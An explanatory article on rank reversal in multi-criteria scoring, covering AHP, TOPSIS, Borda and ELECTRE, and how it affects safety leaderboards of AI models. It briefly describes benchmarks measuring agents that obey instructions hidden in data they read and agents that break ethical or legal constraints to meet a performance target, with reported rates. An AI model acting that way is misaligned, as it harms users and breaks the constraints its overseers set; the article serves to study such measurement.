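# Rank reversal in multi-criteria scoring and in safety rankings of AI systems

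## How safety scores are turned into a ranking

Rank reversal is a change in the order of two options when neither option has changed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares several safety tests, and the order of two AI models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reverses between two of them. InjecAgent tests whether an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. Attacks succeeded against Llama in 42% of cases and against Gemini in none. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to hit a performance target. Gemini broke them in 45% of runs and Llama in 16%.

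Neither gap is likely to be due to chance, because the two models' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on either test. On InjecAgent, the intervals are 29% to 56% for Llama and 0% to 7% for Gemini. On ODCV-Bench, they are 10% to 26% for Llama and 35% to 56% for Gemini. Someone who wanted the safer model would therefore pick Gemini based on InjecAgent and Llama based on ODCV-Bench.

The term "rank reversal" comes from decision analysis, the study of methods for choosing among options that differ on several qualities. Analysts have argued about it since 1983, when Belton and Gear showed that adding a copy of an existing option could change which option a popular method ranked first. Safety rankings of AI models raise a similar problem, but a model's responses go through several steps before the model is placed in a published table, and the order can change at any of them.

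### From a response to a rate

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and a procedure for scoring the responses. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford project, is a convenient example because its designers documented every step from prompts to ranking. It tested 24 models on five existing benchmarks, which range in size from SimpleSafetyTests, with 100 plainly dangerous requests, to BBQ, with 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias.

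A model's answers depend partly on the test settings the tester chooses. These include the wording around the prompt, any standing instructions placed before the conversation (the system prompt), and the sampling temperature, which sets how much chance enters the choice of each next word. Test settings often differ between models in the same table. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, left twelve models on their default settings, so one always produced its most probable continuation while others sampled at temperatures of 0.6 or 0.7.

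A scorer then turns each response into a verdict or a number. The scorer may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier, a human reader or a judge, which is a second language model that follows a written grading prompt. For BBQ, Kaiyom and colleagues used a fixed rule that counts a response as correct if it matches the answer key exactly. For the other four benchmarks, they averaged the grades of two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, after finding that some other candidates refused to grade harmful text. Tests of agents can also be scored from the state of the simulated environment rather than the agent's words. AgentDojo, one of four agent benchmarks examined in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), is scored this way.

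Testers count the verdicts to get a rate, usually the harmful-response rate, which is the share of a model's responses that the scorer labels harmful. The rate depends on which responses they count and how. In ODCV-Bench, four judges grade the severity of each violation, and a run counts towards the misalignment rate only if the median grade is 3 or more. Wang and colleagues excluded outputs the scorer could not read from their InjecAgent scores, and the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across their models. When a scorer marks ambiguous responses 0.5, as in the benchmarks that *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) covers, a tester can keep the half point, convert it to another value or leave the response out.

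The result is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. Pal calculates that a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points with 400 prompts and about 11 points with 80.

### The decision matrix

Once each model has a score on each benchmark, the scores form a table that decision analysts call a decision matrix. Each row is an alternative (an option to be ranked), and each column is a criterion (a quality on which the alternatives differ). In a safety ranking, the alternatives are usually models and the criteria are usually benchmarks. The scores in the matrix below are invented.

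| Model | Harmful-response rate | Injection attacks that succeed | Mean severity of violations (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Q | 10% | 10% | 2.0 |
| R | 20% | 40% | 1.5 |
| S | 40% | 60% | 3.0 |

The analyst cannot add these columns directly, because a percentage and a severity grade are in different units. Normalisation rescales them to a common range. The analyst must also decide whether a higher number means a safer model, and published tables differ on this. Li and colleagues print InjecAgent results so that higher means less safe, while Wang and colleagues subtract the attack rate from 1 so that higher means safer. If the analyst divides severity by 5, then subtracts it and each rate from 1, Model P's scores become 0.96, 0.70 and 0.80.

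The next step is to choose weights and an aggregation rule. A criterion's weight is its share of influence on the combined score, and an aggregation rule is the procedure that turns several scores into one ranking. The most common rule is the weighted sum. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are a model's normalised scores and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights that add up to 1, the combined score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. With equal weights, the example gives the following results.

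| Model | Harmful responses | Injection | Severity | Combined score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Q | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2 |
| R | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 3 |
| S | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 4 |

P dominates R, meaning that it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. As long as these scores don't change, any positive weights will put P above R in a weighted sum. The order of P and Q, however, depends on how much the analyst thinks injection matters, because Q has the better score on injection while P has the better scores on harmful responses and severity.

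Most public safety rankings use a plain average, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. Kaiyom and colleagues took the mean of the five HELM Safety benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, also ranks models by average score on its dashboard. The dashboard's Risk Index covers six tests for high-risk behaviour, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

Benchmarks that have equal weight in an average can still have unequal influence on the ranking. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reproduces the HELM scores of six models from November 2025. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the scores range from 0.40 to 0.98. On each of the other four benchmarks, the best and worst models are no more than 0.08 apart. HarmBench therefore largely determines the ranking, which a reader could not tell from the averages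 alone. Apart from a near-tie between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, the models are in the same order by average as by HarmBench score.

### What can change while the models stay the same

Four things can change the order in such a table without any change in the models themselves.

A ranking can depend on which models are being compared. The invented example uses a fixed scale, since dividing a model's severity by 5 gives the same result whichever other models are on the list. Many analysts instead rescale each column so that the best model on the list gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Every score then depends on which models are included, and adding one can change the gaps between the others and sometimes their order.

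The criteria and their weights can change too. If the analyst gives injection half the total weight and splits the rest evenly, Q rises to 0.83 and P falls to 0.79, so Q moves into first place. Replacing one criterion with another is the extreme case, because it moves all of the old criterion's weight to the new one.

Changing the scorer alters the verdicts but not the responses, so a tester can isolate its effect by storing the responses and grading them again. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that control physical devices, researchers rescored the saved responses of five models with two additional judges while keeping the prompts, reference answers and grading criteria fixed. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the responses of six models fixed and varied only the wording of the judge's instructions, across twelve versions.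 Some closely ranked models swapped places in both experiments.

The remaining kind of change is in the test settings and the sample of prompts, which changes the responses themselves. Two tables can report results for the same benchmark but use different procedures. AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a data page from a Stanford lab, records that the HELM results for that benchmark come from runs without a system prompt. The benchmark's original evaluation tested each model under two set-ups. Li and colleagues ran InjecAgent in its "enhanced" attack setting because almost no attacks succeeded against most of the models in the base setting, and they used 50 of its 1,054 cases.

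A comparison can show the effect of one of these four factors only if it holds the other three fixed. The comparison of Llama and Gemini does not do this, because InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench differ in the behaviour they test, the prompts, the scorer and the number of runs. The most natural reading is that the two models have different weaknesses, but these two results alone cannot rule out that the scoring also contributed.

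### The strict and the loose sense of rank reversal

Decision analysts use "rank reversal" most strictly to mean a change in the order of alternatives when the set of alternatives changes. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (Cabral, Giarda and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way. The definition is based on a requirement called independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether A ranks above B should not depend on whether C is also on the list.

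Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, use the term more loosely, for any reordering that follows a change that should in principle be irrelevant. They separate reversals caused by the set of alternatives from those caused by the method, such as a new numerical scale for the same judgements or a new procedure for deriving weights. Numbered typologies also exist, but they are of limited use here because the numbering varies, so it is safer to name what changed than to cite a number. Cabral and colleagues repeat a list of five types in which the fifth is the removal of a criterion on which all alternatives score the same, which goes beyond their own definition. In another version of the list, the fifth type is a switch from one method to another.

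The change in order between Llama and Gemini is not a rank reversal in the strict sense, because the list of models stayed the same. It arguably isn't one in Mazurek and Calvo's sense either, because replacing a test of injection with a test of constraint-breaking is hardly an irrelevant modification, and a model may well be good at one and bad at the other. It is a rank reversal only in the loosest sense, in which the order changes while the models stay the same.

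A reversal in the strict sense arises from the arithmetic, so a different normalisation or aggregation rule may prevent it. When two sound tests rank two models in opposite orders, changing the arithmetic does not remove the real differences between the models, such as in their resistance to injection. This kind of reversal can help a buyer who knows which risk matters more.

Analysts disagree about whether a reversal is a fault, even in the strict sense. According to *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023), some type of reversal occurs in virtually every method for combining criteria. Cabral and colleagues describe the two main camps. Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) treated reversals as irregularities that a reliable method should not show. Figueira and Roy (2009) replied that these methods are meant to help people decide, and that there is no true ranking for a method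 to find.

### Measuring how far two orders agree

Almost any two rankings differ somewhere, so researchers need to measure how much. Kendall's tau is the most direct measure for rank reversal because it counts reversed pairs. Two rankings agree on a pair of models if they put the same model ahead, and disagree if they put the pair in opposite order. Tau is the number of pairs they agree on minus the number they disagree on, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other.

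In the invented matrix, the models rank P, Q, R, S by harmful-response rate and Q, P, R, S by injection. Four models form six pairs. Only P and Q change places, so five pairs agree and one disagrees, and tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

Twelve models form 66 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in otherwise identical rankings lowers tau only from 1 to 0.97. A given tau below 1 therefore represents more swaps in a long list than in a short one. Swapping first and second place lowers tau as much as swapping the last two, though a buyer would care far more about the first swap. On InjecAgent, ten of the twelve models that Li and colleagues tested had an attack success rate of zero, which leaves no order among those ten to compare. Li and colleagues therefore report tau-b, a version of tau that adjusts for ties.

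Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient calculated on rank positions instead of scores. It also runs from −1 to 1, and it is 0.80 for the two orders above. Kendall's W measures agreement among several rankings at once, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. It is 0.78 for the three criteria in the invented matrix.

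## How adding an alternative reverses a ranking in decision analysis

Belton and Gear's 1983 example challenged the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), then a new method and now one of the most widely used in decision analysis. The example has three alternatives and three criteria, and a reader can check it with a calculator.

### The analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book, is meant for people who find it hard to score each alternative but can compare two at a time. The decision-maker arranges the problem as a hierarchy, with the goal at the top, the criteria below it and the alternatives at the bottom. For each criterion, they compare the alternatives in pairs and state how strongly they prefer one to the other, from 1 (no preference) to 9 (extreme preference). They compare the criteria in the same way to get the weights.

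The analyst enters the answers for one criterion in a square matrix C, where the entry in row i and column j is how many times better alternative i is than alternative j. The scores for that criterion, which AHP users call priorities, are the entries of the principal eigenvector of C, the vector w that satisfies Cw = λw for the largest possible λ.

The priorities are simple to calculate when the pairwise comparisons are consistent. Suppose A is 8 times as good as C and B is 9 times as good as C. Consistency then requires B to be 9/8 times as good as A. Every column of the comparison matrix is a multiple of (8, 9, 1), and so is the eigenvector. The analyst divides each number by their sum, 18, so that the priorities add up to 1. Finally, the analyst takes a weighted sum of each alternative's priorities across the criteria.

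### The example in full

Belton and Gear's example has three equally weighted criteria, on which A scores (1, 9, 8), B scores (9, 1, 9) and C scores (1, 1, 1). The scores total 11, 11 and 18 on the three criteria. Dividing each score by its criterion's total and averaging the results gives priorities of about 0.45 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.08 for C.

| Alternative | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Combined score |
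|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/11 | 9/11 | 8/18 | 0.451 |
| B | 9/11 | 1/11 | 9/18 | 0.470 |
| C | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1/18 | 0.079 |

B is in first place. Now add D, an exact copy of B. The column sums rise to 20, 12 and 27.

| Alternative | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/20 | 9/12 | 8/27 | 0.365 |
| B | 9/20 | 1/12 | 9/27 | 0.289 |
| C | 1/20 | 1/12 | 1/27 | 0.057 |
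| D | 9/20 | 1/12 | 9/27 | 0.289 |

A now leads by a wide margin, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or the importance of any criterion. *A Critical Review of Popular Multi-Criteria Decision Making Methodlogies* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2013) reprints the example with the same fractions and the same reversal, but its totals for the second table (0.356 for A and 0.295 for B) are slightly wrong given those fractions.

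The ranking still reverses without the value 9/8, which Saaty's scale does not permit because it has only whole numbers and their reciprocals. Peng, Liu and Wu (2025) replaced 9/8 with 1 in the comparison matrices and recalculated the eigenvectors with and without a near copy of B. B led by 0.464 to 0.457 before the copy was added, and A led by 0.373 to 0.290 afterwards.

Removing an alternative can also reverse a ranking. In another example from Shin and colleagues, A scores (57, 3), B scores (33, 4) and C scores (10, 3) on two criteria with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. A ranks first with a total of 0.381, ahead of B at 0.379 and C at 0.240. Without C, B beats A by 0.510 to 0.490, even though both A and B dominate C and there would be no sensible reason to choose it.

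### Why the order changes

Let aⱼ and bⱼ be the raw scores of A and B on criterion j, wⱼ the weight of that criterion and Nⱼ its normaliser, the number by which the analyst divides every score in the column. A's combined score is the sum of wⱼaⱼ/Nⱼ over all the criteria. Subtracting B's score gives A's lead:

A's lead over B = Σ wⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ)/Nⱼ

Alternatives C and D do not appear in this formula, so they can affect A's lead only through Nⱼ. In AHP, Nⱼ is the column sum, which changes whenever an alternative is added or removed.

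In Belton and Gear's example, A's raw lead over B is −8, +8 and −1 on the three criteria. Without D, the formula gives A a lead of (−8/11 + 8/11 − 1/18)/3, or −0.019. The first two criteria cancel, and the third puts B slightly ahead. With D, A's lead becomes (−8/20 + 8/12 − 1/27)/3, or +0.077, which puts A ahead. The first two criteria no longer cancel because adding D raises the normaliser of criterion 1 from 11 to 20, but that of criterion 2 only from 11 to 12.

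One raw point on criterion j is worth wⱼ/Nⱼ, which is the criterion's effective weight. Adding the new alternative changes these effective weights, even though the stated weights stay at one-third each.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normaliser without D | 11 | 11 | 18 |
| Normaliser with D | 20 | 12 | 27 |
| Share of real weight without D | 38% | 38% | 23% |
| Share of real weight with D | 29% | 49% | 22% |

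This also explains why adding a copy of an alternative hurts the original. A new alternative adds most to the column sums of the criteria where it scores highest, so those criteria lose the most influence. A copy of B scores highest on the same criteria as B, so it reduces the influence of B's strengths and gives relatively more to criterion 2, where A is strong.

Adding an alternative can reverse a ranking even if it is not a copy of an existing one. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (Wedley and Wijnmalen, 2004) starts with two options that score 0.477 and 0.523 on five subcriteria. It then adds a third that is better than both on two of the subcriteria and worse than both on two others. The option that scored 0.477 now leads with 0.346, the new one scores 0.333, and the previous leader drops to last with 0.321.

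They attribute the reversal to renormalisation, which changes the unit of measurement each time, so weights chosen for the old unit no longer fit. When they adjust the weights to match the new unit, the scores become 0.283, 0.311 and 0.406. The first two options return to their original order, and the new option ranks first. The option that ranked first before the adjustment is now last, so without the adjustment the analyst would have chosen the worst of the three.

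Adding or removing an option can reverse a ranking only if it changes the criteria's normalisers by different factors, so reversal cannot happen with a single criterion. If every normaliser grew by the same factor, all the priorities would change but their order would not. Wang and Elhag, in *An approach to avoiding rank reversal in AHP*, attribute reversal more simply to the change in the priorities when an option joins or leaves, which is right but incomplete.

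Inconsistent answers can also cause reversals, but by a different mechanism. Mazurek and Calvo took six items from a NASA exercise in which astronauts compared possible features of a space station in pairs. Trash removal ranks just above a room table when "more important" counts as 2, the value in NASA's manual, but below it when the value is 4 or more, even though the answers and the list of items stay the same. Belton and Gear's example has perfectly consistent answers, so inconsistency cannot explain its reversal.

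### Which pairs are safe

A new alternative changes only the real weights in the formula for A's lead. If one alternative dominates another, its weighted sum is higher under any positive weights, so adding other alternatives can't reverse their order. Two alternatives can change places only if each is better than the other on some criterion, and if they are nearly tied, a small shift in the weights is enough.

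Fixed normalisers also rule out reversal, because adding an alternative then leaves every term in A's lead unchanged. For example, an analyst could divide by the maximum possible score or by a reference value chosen in advance.

Dividing by the highest score on the list is only a partial solution, because a new alternative can set a new maximum. Belton and Gear proposed this method in 1983, and it works in their example, where the highest score on each criterion is 9 with or without D, so B stays ahead. But if the new alternative instead scores 11 on criterion 1 and no more than 9 on the others, the divisor for criterion 1 rises from 9 to 11, and A overtakes B by 0.660 to 0.643. Saaty and Vargas replied with a counterexample.

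Min-max scaling subtracts the column's minimum from each score and divides by the range, so the best alternative on the list gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It can have the same problem, because a new alternative that sets a new maximum or minimum changes the range. Subtracting B's score from A's cancels the minimum, so the formula still holds, with Nⱼ equal to the range.

Shin and colleagues give an example with four alternatives, in which B scores 0.498 and D scores 0.357. They then add a fifth, E, which ranks last. E's very low score on the second criterion doubles the range of scores from 10 to 20, which halves the criterion's influence. B, which had the best score on that criterion, stays at 0.498, while D rises to 0.524 and overtakes it.

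Multiplication avoids the problem altogether. In a weighted product, the analyst raises each normalised score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The ratio of A's score to B's is then

A's score / B's score = Π (aⱼ/bⱼ)^wⱼ

The normalisers cancel in the ratio because A and B have the same one on each criterion. In Belton and Gear's example, the raw products are 1 × 9 × 8 = 72 for A and 9 × 1 × 9 = 81 for B, so B wins with or without D. Barzilai and Golany propose a multiplicative version of AHP for this reason in *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices*.

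With the weighted product, a single zero reduces an alternative's whole score to zero, however good its other scores are. The normalisers cancel in a ratio of two scores only if the analyst divides by them. Min-max scaling subtracts the minimum first, and that subtraction does not cancel.

### Distance to the best and worst: TOPSIS

TOPSIS (Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution) ranks alternatives by their distances from two hypothetical ones. After normalising and weighting the scores, the analyst constructs an ideal, which has the best score among the listed alternatives on every criterion, and an anti-ideal, which has the worst. If S⁺ is an alternative's straight-line distance from the ideal and S⁻ is its distance from the anti-ideal, its closeness score is S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻), and the alternative with the highest score ranks first.

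A new alternative can change the normalisers in this calculation, as in AHP, and can also move the ideal or the anti-ideal. *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS* (Shih, Shyur and Hu, 2026) demonstrates this with a textbook problem about choosing a fighter aircraft. It compares four aircraft on three equally weighted criteria and divides each score by the highest in its column. The third aircraft beats the fourth by 0.3800 to 0.3776.

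Adding a fifth aircraft that only equals the best existing score on the second criterion, 2,700, doesn't change the order of the others. But when the fifth aircraft's score on that criterion is raised to 20% above the old maximum, the fourth aircraft has overtaken the third, by about 0.310 to 0.307. The third aircraft has a better score than the fourth on the second criterion, and the new maximum makes that advantage count for less.

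Shih and colleagues conclude that the risk of rank reversal is greatest when two alternatives are almost tied and the leader is ahead on the criterion whose maximum rises. Two alternatives do not switch order if one dominates the other, because the dominating alternative is never further from the ideal or closer to the anti-ideal than the other.

The direction of a reversal can depend on the method. Shin and colleagues apply min-max scaling and TOPSIS to their table of four alternatives and then remove D. Under min-max scaling, C leads B before the removal and B leads C after it. Under TOPSIS, B leads before and C leads after. An analyst who saw only the min-max result might conclude that D had lowered B's position relative to C, while one who saw only the TOPSIS result might conclude that D had raised it.

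### Counting places: the Borda rule

Adding an alternative can also reverse the order under the Borda rule, which discards the raw scores and so needs no normalisation. The rule adds up each alternative's positions on the criteria, and the lowest total wins.

The example in Shin and colleagues is an election with 60 voters and three candidates. Each voter plays the part of a criterion.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
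|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | A | B | C |
| 17 | B | C | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 8 | C | B | A |

B wins with the lowest total, 111 points, ahead of A with 122 and C with 127. If C withdraws and nobody changes their mind about A and B, A beats B by 87 points to 93. If B withdraws instead, C beats A by 85 to 95, although A finished ahead of C when all three were candidates.

The ranking reverses because the Borda rule measures the gap between two candidates by the number of places between them. The 17 voters who rank B first and A last put C in between, so each gives B a two-place lead over A. No voter who prefers A to B puts C between them. When C leaves, each of those 17 voters gives B a lead of only one place, and A beats B by 33 votes to 27. Arrow's theorem shows that such dependence on other candidates is hard to avoid when a voting rule uses only rankings.

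### Pairwise contests: ELECTRE

The ELECTRE methods, which are popular in civil and environmental engineering, start by comparing alternatives in pairs. For each pair, a and b, the analyst calculates a concordance index and a discordance index. The concordance index is the share of the total weight on criteria where a is at least as good as b. The discordance index is based on the criterion where b beats a by the most. If concordance is high enough and discordance low enough, a "outranks" b. The analyst then builds the final ranking from all the outranking relations, working once from the top down and once from the bottom up.

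In *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods* (2006, in print 2008), Wang and Triantaphyllou test a slightly different change from Belton and Gear's. They replace an alternative that is not the best with a worse one and check whether the winner changes.

One example is a choice among five sites for a wastewater plant in Ireland, judged on seven criteria. ELECTRE II ranks site 2 first, followed by sites 5, 3, 1 and 4. If site 3's score drops by one point on every criterion, sites 2 and 5 tie for first place. Neither of these two outranks the other directly, so their order depends on the other sites. With its lower scores, site 3 no longer outranks site 1, and the procedure can no longer separate sites 2 and 5.

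Wang and Triantaphyllou attribute most such reversals to this last stage, in which an alternative's position depends on the results of all the others. They also find that normalisation contributes. In ELECTRE II, the analyst divides the discordance by the largest difference between any two alternatives, so changing one alternative can affect whether a second outranks a third.

### How often it happens

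To estimate how often rank reversals occur, Wang and Triantaphyllou generated random decision problems with 3 to 21 alternatives. They used 3 to 31 criteria for ELECTRE II and 3 to 61 for ELECTRE III, a version that treats small differences between scores as ties. For each combination of size and method, they created 10,000 problems, ranked the alternatives, made one randomly chosen non-winner worse and ranked them again.

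The results appear only as curves, on graphs whose scales end at 20% for ELECTRE II and 25% for ELECTRE III, so the winner changed in at most about that share of the problems, even in the worst combinations. This rate usually rose with the number of alternatives. As the number of criteria grew, it rose at first and then fell.

These figures understate how many problems are vulnerable, because the researchers tried only one replacement per problem and a different one might have changed the winner. The scores were also random rather than taken from real decisions. Wang and Triantaphyllou note that reversals tend to occur when alternatives are very close, so the rate in practice depends on how close the real options are.

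They also tested ten problems from published studies, including choices of waste-management systems and power plants. The winner changed in six of them, counting cases where a tie for first place formed or broke. In a second test, they ranked the alternatives two at a time and found contradictions, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, in nine of the ten problems. When pairwise results contradict each other in this way, no full ranking can agree with all of them.

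These rates apply to ELECTRE when a worse alternative replaces an existing one. They do not measure how often adding an alternative would reverse a ranking produced by AHP or by a weighted sum with min-max scaling.

### Is a reversal a mistake?

Belton and Gear presented their example as a shortcoming of AHP. Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, went further and called the method's rankings "arbitrary". He objected that users set the weights of the criteria without reference to the alternatives.

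In Belton and Gear's example, the weights are equal and the column sums are 11, 11 and 18, so 11 points on criterion 1 count as much as 11 on criterion 2 or 18 on criterion 3. After D is added, 20 points on criterion 1 count as much as 12 on criterion 2 or 27 on criterion 3. Someone who says that the three criteria are equally important probably has neither set of equivalences in mind. If so, the original ranking, with B ahead of A, was no better justified than the later one, and the reversal exposed a problem already present in the original calculation.

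Saaty and Vargas replied in 1984 that a new alternative can legitimately change the decision. For example, a collector may prefer one print to another partly because nobody else has a copy, then reverse that preference when a second copy turns up. In *Rank Preservation and Reversal in Decision Making*, Saaty (2015) argues that no theorem proves that rank must always be preserved, and that none could, because there are many real examples of reasonable reversals.

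Peng and colleagues recount that two other defenders, Harker and Vargas, criticised the example because D is an exact copy of B, and that Dyer responded with a near copy. If D scores (8, 1, 8), B dominates it, but A still overtakes B, by 0.370 to 0.301.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, Saaty accepts that the order of independent alternatives must stay the same when others are added or removed, unless the change introduces new criteria or alters people's judgements. In *A Correct Approach on Adding Criteria in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Yoon and Sohn (2013) therefore say that analysts should divide by the column sum only if the alternatives depend on one another, and otherwise rate each against a fixed standard or ideal. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP*, a short 1995 article, concludes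 that reversal does not in itself invalidate the method, but that users must identify the situations the method suits.

Saaty is right that an option's value can depend on what else is available, but dividing by the column sum represents this poorly. It reduces the influence of every criterion on which the added option scores well, including those where scarcity is irrelevant, such as running costs. It also produces reversals that scarcity cannot explain. In the example where removing C puts B ahead of A, C had the same score as A on the second criterion. Removing C makes that score rarer, which should help A if it helps either option, but B gains instead. An analyst who cares about uniqueness can add it as a criterion, so that others can see and question its weight.

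Belton, Gear and Dyer are right when each score describes a property of the alternative itself. A pump does not break down more often because a similar pump has come on the market, and an AI model does not give more harmful responses because another company has released a near copy of it. If analysts learn something about an existing option from the new one, such as a fault that the two share, they should correct the existing option's score directly.

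## How the set of models compared changes an AI leaderboard

When an AI leaderboard scores models against each other instead of against a fixed standard, the release of a new model can change the order of the existing ones. The mean win rate is a common score of this kind.

### Mean win rate

A model's mean win rate is the share of other models that it beats on a task, averaged over all the tasks in a benchmark. HELM, the Stanford project that later produced HELM Safety, used it to rank general-purpose language models. The score depends only on which model did better, so a leaderboard can combine percentages, seconds and severity grades without converting them to a common scale.

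If there are m models and no ties, a model that ranks r-th on a task beats m − r of its m − 1 rivals. Averaging over the tasks gives

mean win rate = (m − average rank) / (m − 1)

Since m is the same for every model, sorting by mean win rate gives the same order as sorting by average rank. This is the Borda rule with tasks as the voters, so adding or removing one model can reverse the order of two others.

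Suppose a leaderboard ranks Models A and B on five safety benchmarks, and Model C then joins. The orders below are invented.

| Benchmarks | Order without C | Order with C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A, B | A, B, C |
| 4 and 5 | B, A | B, C, A |

Without C, A leads B with a win rate of 60% to 40%. With C, each model has ten contests. A wins six and B wins seven, so B leads by 70% to 60%. C finishes last with 20%, but adding it reverses the order of A and B because B beats C on all five benchmarks and A beats C on only three.

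Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give a similar example with nine tasks. Two models tie for first place with ten wins each. A newcomer that loses to the second of them on every task then breaks the tie in that model's favour, by 19 wins to 16. (The paper prints 17, which is a slip.)

As in the election example, a new model changes the gap between A and B only on tasks where it ranks between them. If one of them is ahead on every task, new models can't reverse their order. Otherwise, however large the overall lead, it can be reversed by adding enough models that rank between A and B only on tasks where the trailing model is ahead.

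### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this kind of problem is not peculiar to the Borda rule. With at least three models and at least two criteria, no rule that uses only the models' order on each criterion can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule gives a complete ranking, without contradictions, for every possible pattern of orders.
- If every criterion puts A ahead of B, the ranking does too.
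- No single criterion always decides the ranking by itself.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each criterion orders those two.

Mean win rate meets the first three conditions and fails the fourth.

The theorem shows that some pattern of results would break one of the conditions. That pattern may never occur, so the theorem does not show how often a leaderboard will go wrong. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) argues that demanding a rule that works for every pattern is unreasonable, because the criteria in a benchmark are related in predictable ways. This is a fair point about a finished table, but the theorem matters more to someone who must choose a rule before knowing which models will join.

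Arrow's theorem also doesn't cover rules that use the size of the scores. A weighted sum of absolute scores keeps A and B in the same order whichever other models are on the list, but someone has to decide how many points on one benchmark are worth a point on another. Zhang and Hardt object that such scales are arbitrary and that one task can dominate the average, much as HarmBench does in HELM Safety.

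### How far newcomers can move the leaders

Zhang and Hardt also appear to have made the first systematic measurement of this effect on AI leaderboards. They studied eleven leaderboards that rank by win rate. One covers code generation. Three come from HELM and compare 67 language models each. The other seven come from HEIM, a related project that compares 26 text-to-image models, and one of these covers nudity in the images.

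They measured the diversity and sensitivity of each leaderboard. Diversity is 1 minus Kendall's W, so it is 0 when every task gives the same ranking of models and close to 1 when the rankings hardly agree. To measure sensitivity, they ranked the top 20% of models on their own, then searched the remaining 80% for the group of models whose addition would change that order most. They recorded the share of model pairs whose order reversed and the largest change in any one model's rank, as a fraction of the largest change possible.

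On more than half of the eleven leaderboards, at least one leading model moved at least half the length of the list. On HEIM's automated ranking of aesthetic quality, 40% of the pairs among the top fifth of models reversed. The top fifth of 26 models is about five models, which form ten pairs, so roughly four pairs reversed.

These figures are close to the worst case because the search picked the new models that would disrupt the ranking most, and real leaderboards do not add models that way. The results show how much the order of the leading models can depend on which weaker models are included, but not how often an ordinary release changes that order.

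Sensitivity tended to rise with diversity, with a correlation of 0.61 for the share of reversed pairs and 0.50 for the largest move. Some link is inevitable because no pair can reverse when all the tasks agree. The fitted line also includes two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, so the link among real leaderboards may be weaker than it looks.

Zhang and Hardt found a closer link, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77, on seven benchmarks that rank by average score. Their test was different, because adding models cannot reverse an order based on average scores. They instead replaced some of the correct answers with random ones, in different proportions for each task. This reversed 54% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers openly available models. It reversed 11% on GLUE and 12% on SuperGLUE, two sets of language-understanding tasks whose tasks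 agree much more closely.

Random answers shrink the gaps between models on a task, which affects the ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight. In the main experiment, the search could leave 1% or less of a task's answers intact, which nearly removes the task from the average and is hard to call an irrelevant change. When the search had to keep at least half of the answers, 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard still reversed.

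### Adding a single model

Gordienko and colleagues tested a smaller change, using HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models with complete data by their average rank on accuracy, running time and response length. When they added one more model, at least one pair among the original 15 switched order in 44 of the 57 subjects.

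In high school world history, the added model was Llama 2. It was less accurate than the other 15 models and finished last, but adding it moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, which widened GPT-3.5's advantage over Claude 3 Opus on running time.

Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and a subject counts among the 44 out of 57 if even one pair reverses, so most of the ranking may still be stable. The three criteria also conflict more than several measures of the same quality would, because accurate models are often slower. Even so, adding a single model was enough to change the order, whereas Zhang and Hardt had searched for the group of models that would disrupt it most.

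### Majority contests and cycles

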